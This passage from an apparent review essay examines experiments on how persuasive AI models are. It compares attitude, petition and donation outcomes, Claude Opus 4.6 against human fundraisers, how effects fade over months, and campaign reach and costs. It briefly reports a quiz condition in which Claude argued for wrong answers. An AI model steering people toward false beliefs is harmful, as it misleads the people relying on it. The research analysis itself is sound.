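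The correlation between the versions' effects on attitudes and their effects on signing was 0.05. With only 15 versions, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and random error in each version's result would also make any relationship look weaker than it is. By contrast, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which compares results from 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation in messages, finds that messages' relative effectiveness is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behavior.

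The difference may be partly because many people already agreed with the petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who had. Someone who strongly favors disarmament cannot move much higher on an attitude scale but may never have signed a petition. If an argument persuaded that person to sign, a study that measured only attitudes would miss it.

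In the fourth experiment against human experts, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

The same experiment shows why ratings are a poor guide to what persuaded people. The model was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, and people rated it 10 points higher than the fundraisers on this. But its lead was even larger for helping people plan and building up their commitment, which it was not instructed to do. The researchers suggest that people who feel convinced may rate everything about the conversation more favorably.

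A rating measures only someone's impression of an argument. A donation is better evidence of influence because the donor gives up money, though in this case only money they had just received. But a donation doesn't show that the donor's beliefs became more accurate, or even changed. For a researcher who wants to know what people think of a policy, a change in stated attitude compared with a control group is more relevant than a donation, even though people give up nothing by stating an attitude.

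### Guessing the aim, and what lasts

Having the control group talk to a chatbot about something neutral accounts for any general effect of a pleasant conversation and for changes that would have happened anyway, but not for the effect of participants guessing what the researchers want. Someone who has just spent 14 minutes reading arguments for a policy can tell that the study is about persuasion, and may report a change of mind to be helpful.

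Comparing two persuaders partly solves this problem, because participants in both groups can guess the study's aim. Politeness could therefore account for some of the models' effect of about 13 points but is less likely to explain their advantage over the debaters. Paying people for correct answers, as in the quiz, also discourages them from agreeing just to be helpful. Requiring a real name and email address on a petition similarly gives people a reason not to sign just to be polite.

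In September 2026, the researchers who had matched models against experts asked the participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the effect of talking to a model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The models' advantage over humans was still detectable, at 1.5 points.

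The researchers argue that politeness is unlikely to last for months, which is a good reason to think that some of the attitude change was real. But about six sevenths of the change had disappeared by the follow-up, which can't show how much of what disappeared people had forgotten and how much they had never believed. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either persuader.

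### Outside the laboratory

Every experiment in this section paid people to take part, and most campaigns can't pay voters to read arguments for 14 minutes. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part, because getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is even harder. Simon therefore doubts that AI persuasion will make as much difference as some people claim. Simon cites an experiment during real election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland as evidence that AI can persuade, but even there the researchers assigned people to talk to a chatbot.

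Hackenburg and colleagues accept that it may be difficult to get people to engage like this outside a paid survey, and low participation would make the average effect much smaller. If a campaign invites a million people to talk to a chatbot and 1% of them do, an effect of 12.9 points on those 10,000 people averages about 0.13 points across everyone invited. After ten months, when the effect is 1.9 points, the average is about 0.02. The same response rate would look more useful to the organizers of a petition, because a 19.7-point increase in signing among 10,000 people means almost 2,000 extra signatures.

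Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by a language model, compared with $100 using traditional methods. This saving is real but far less dramatic than the models' results against human experts.

The best reply is that many people already talk to chatbots by choice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people use them every week, sometimes to discuss politics, and that some social media users call on them during public arguments. A chatbot company already has its users' attention, can decide which positions the chatbot argues for, and may reach the same person many times. Campaigns have also reportedly begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters.

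This reply is convincing about access but doesn't settle how large the effect is. The models in the experiments had instructions to persuade, whereas a chatbot answering a question about a tax proposal normally has none. Repeated conversations might maintain an effect that would otherwise fade, but people in the quiz became more resistant to Claude within ten questions when it argued for wrong answers. Simon's argument is therefore stronger for a campaign trying to reach strangers than for a chatbot people already consult. To test the effect outside the laboratory, researchers would need to offer a conversation to randomly chosen people and later measure the views of everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it.
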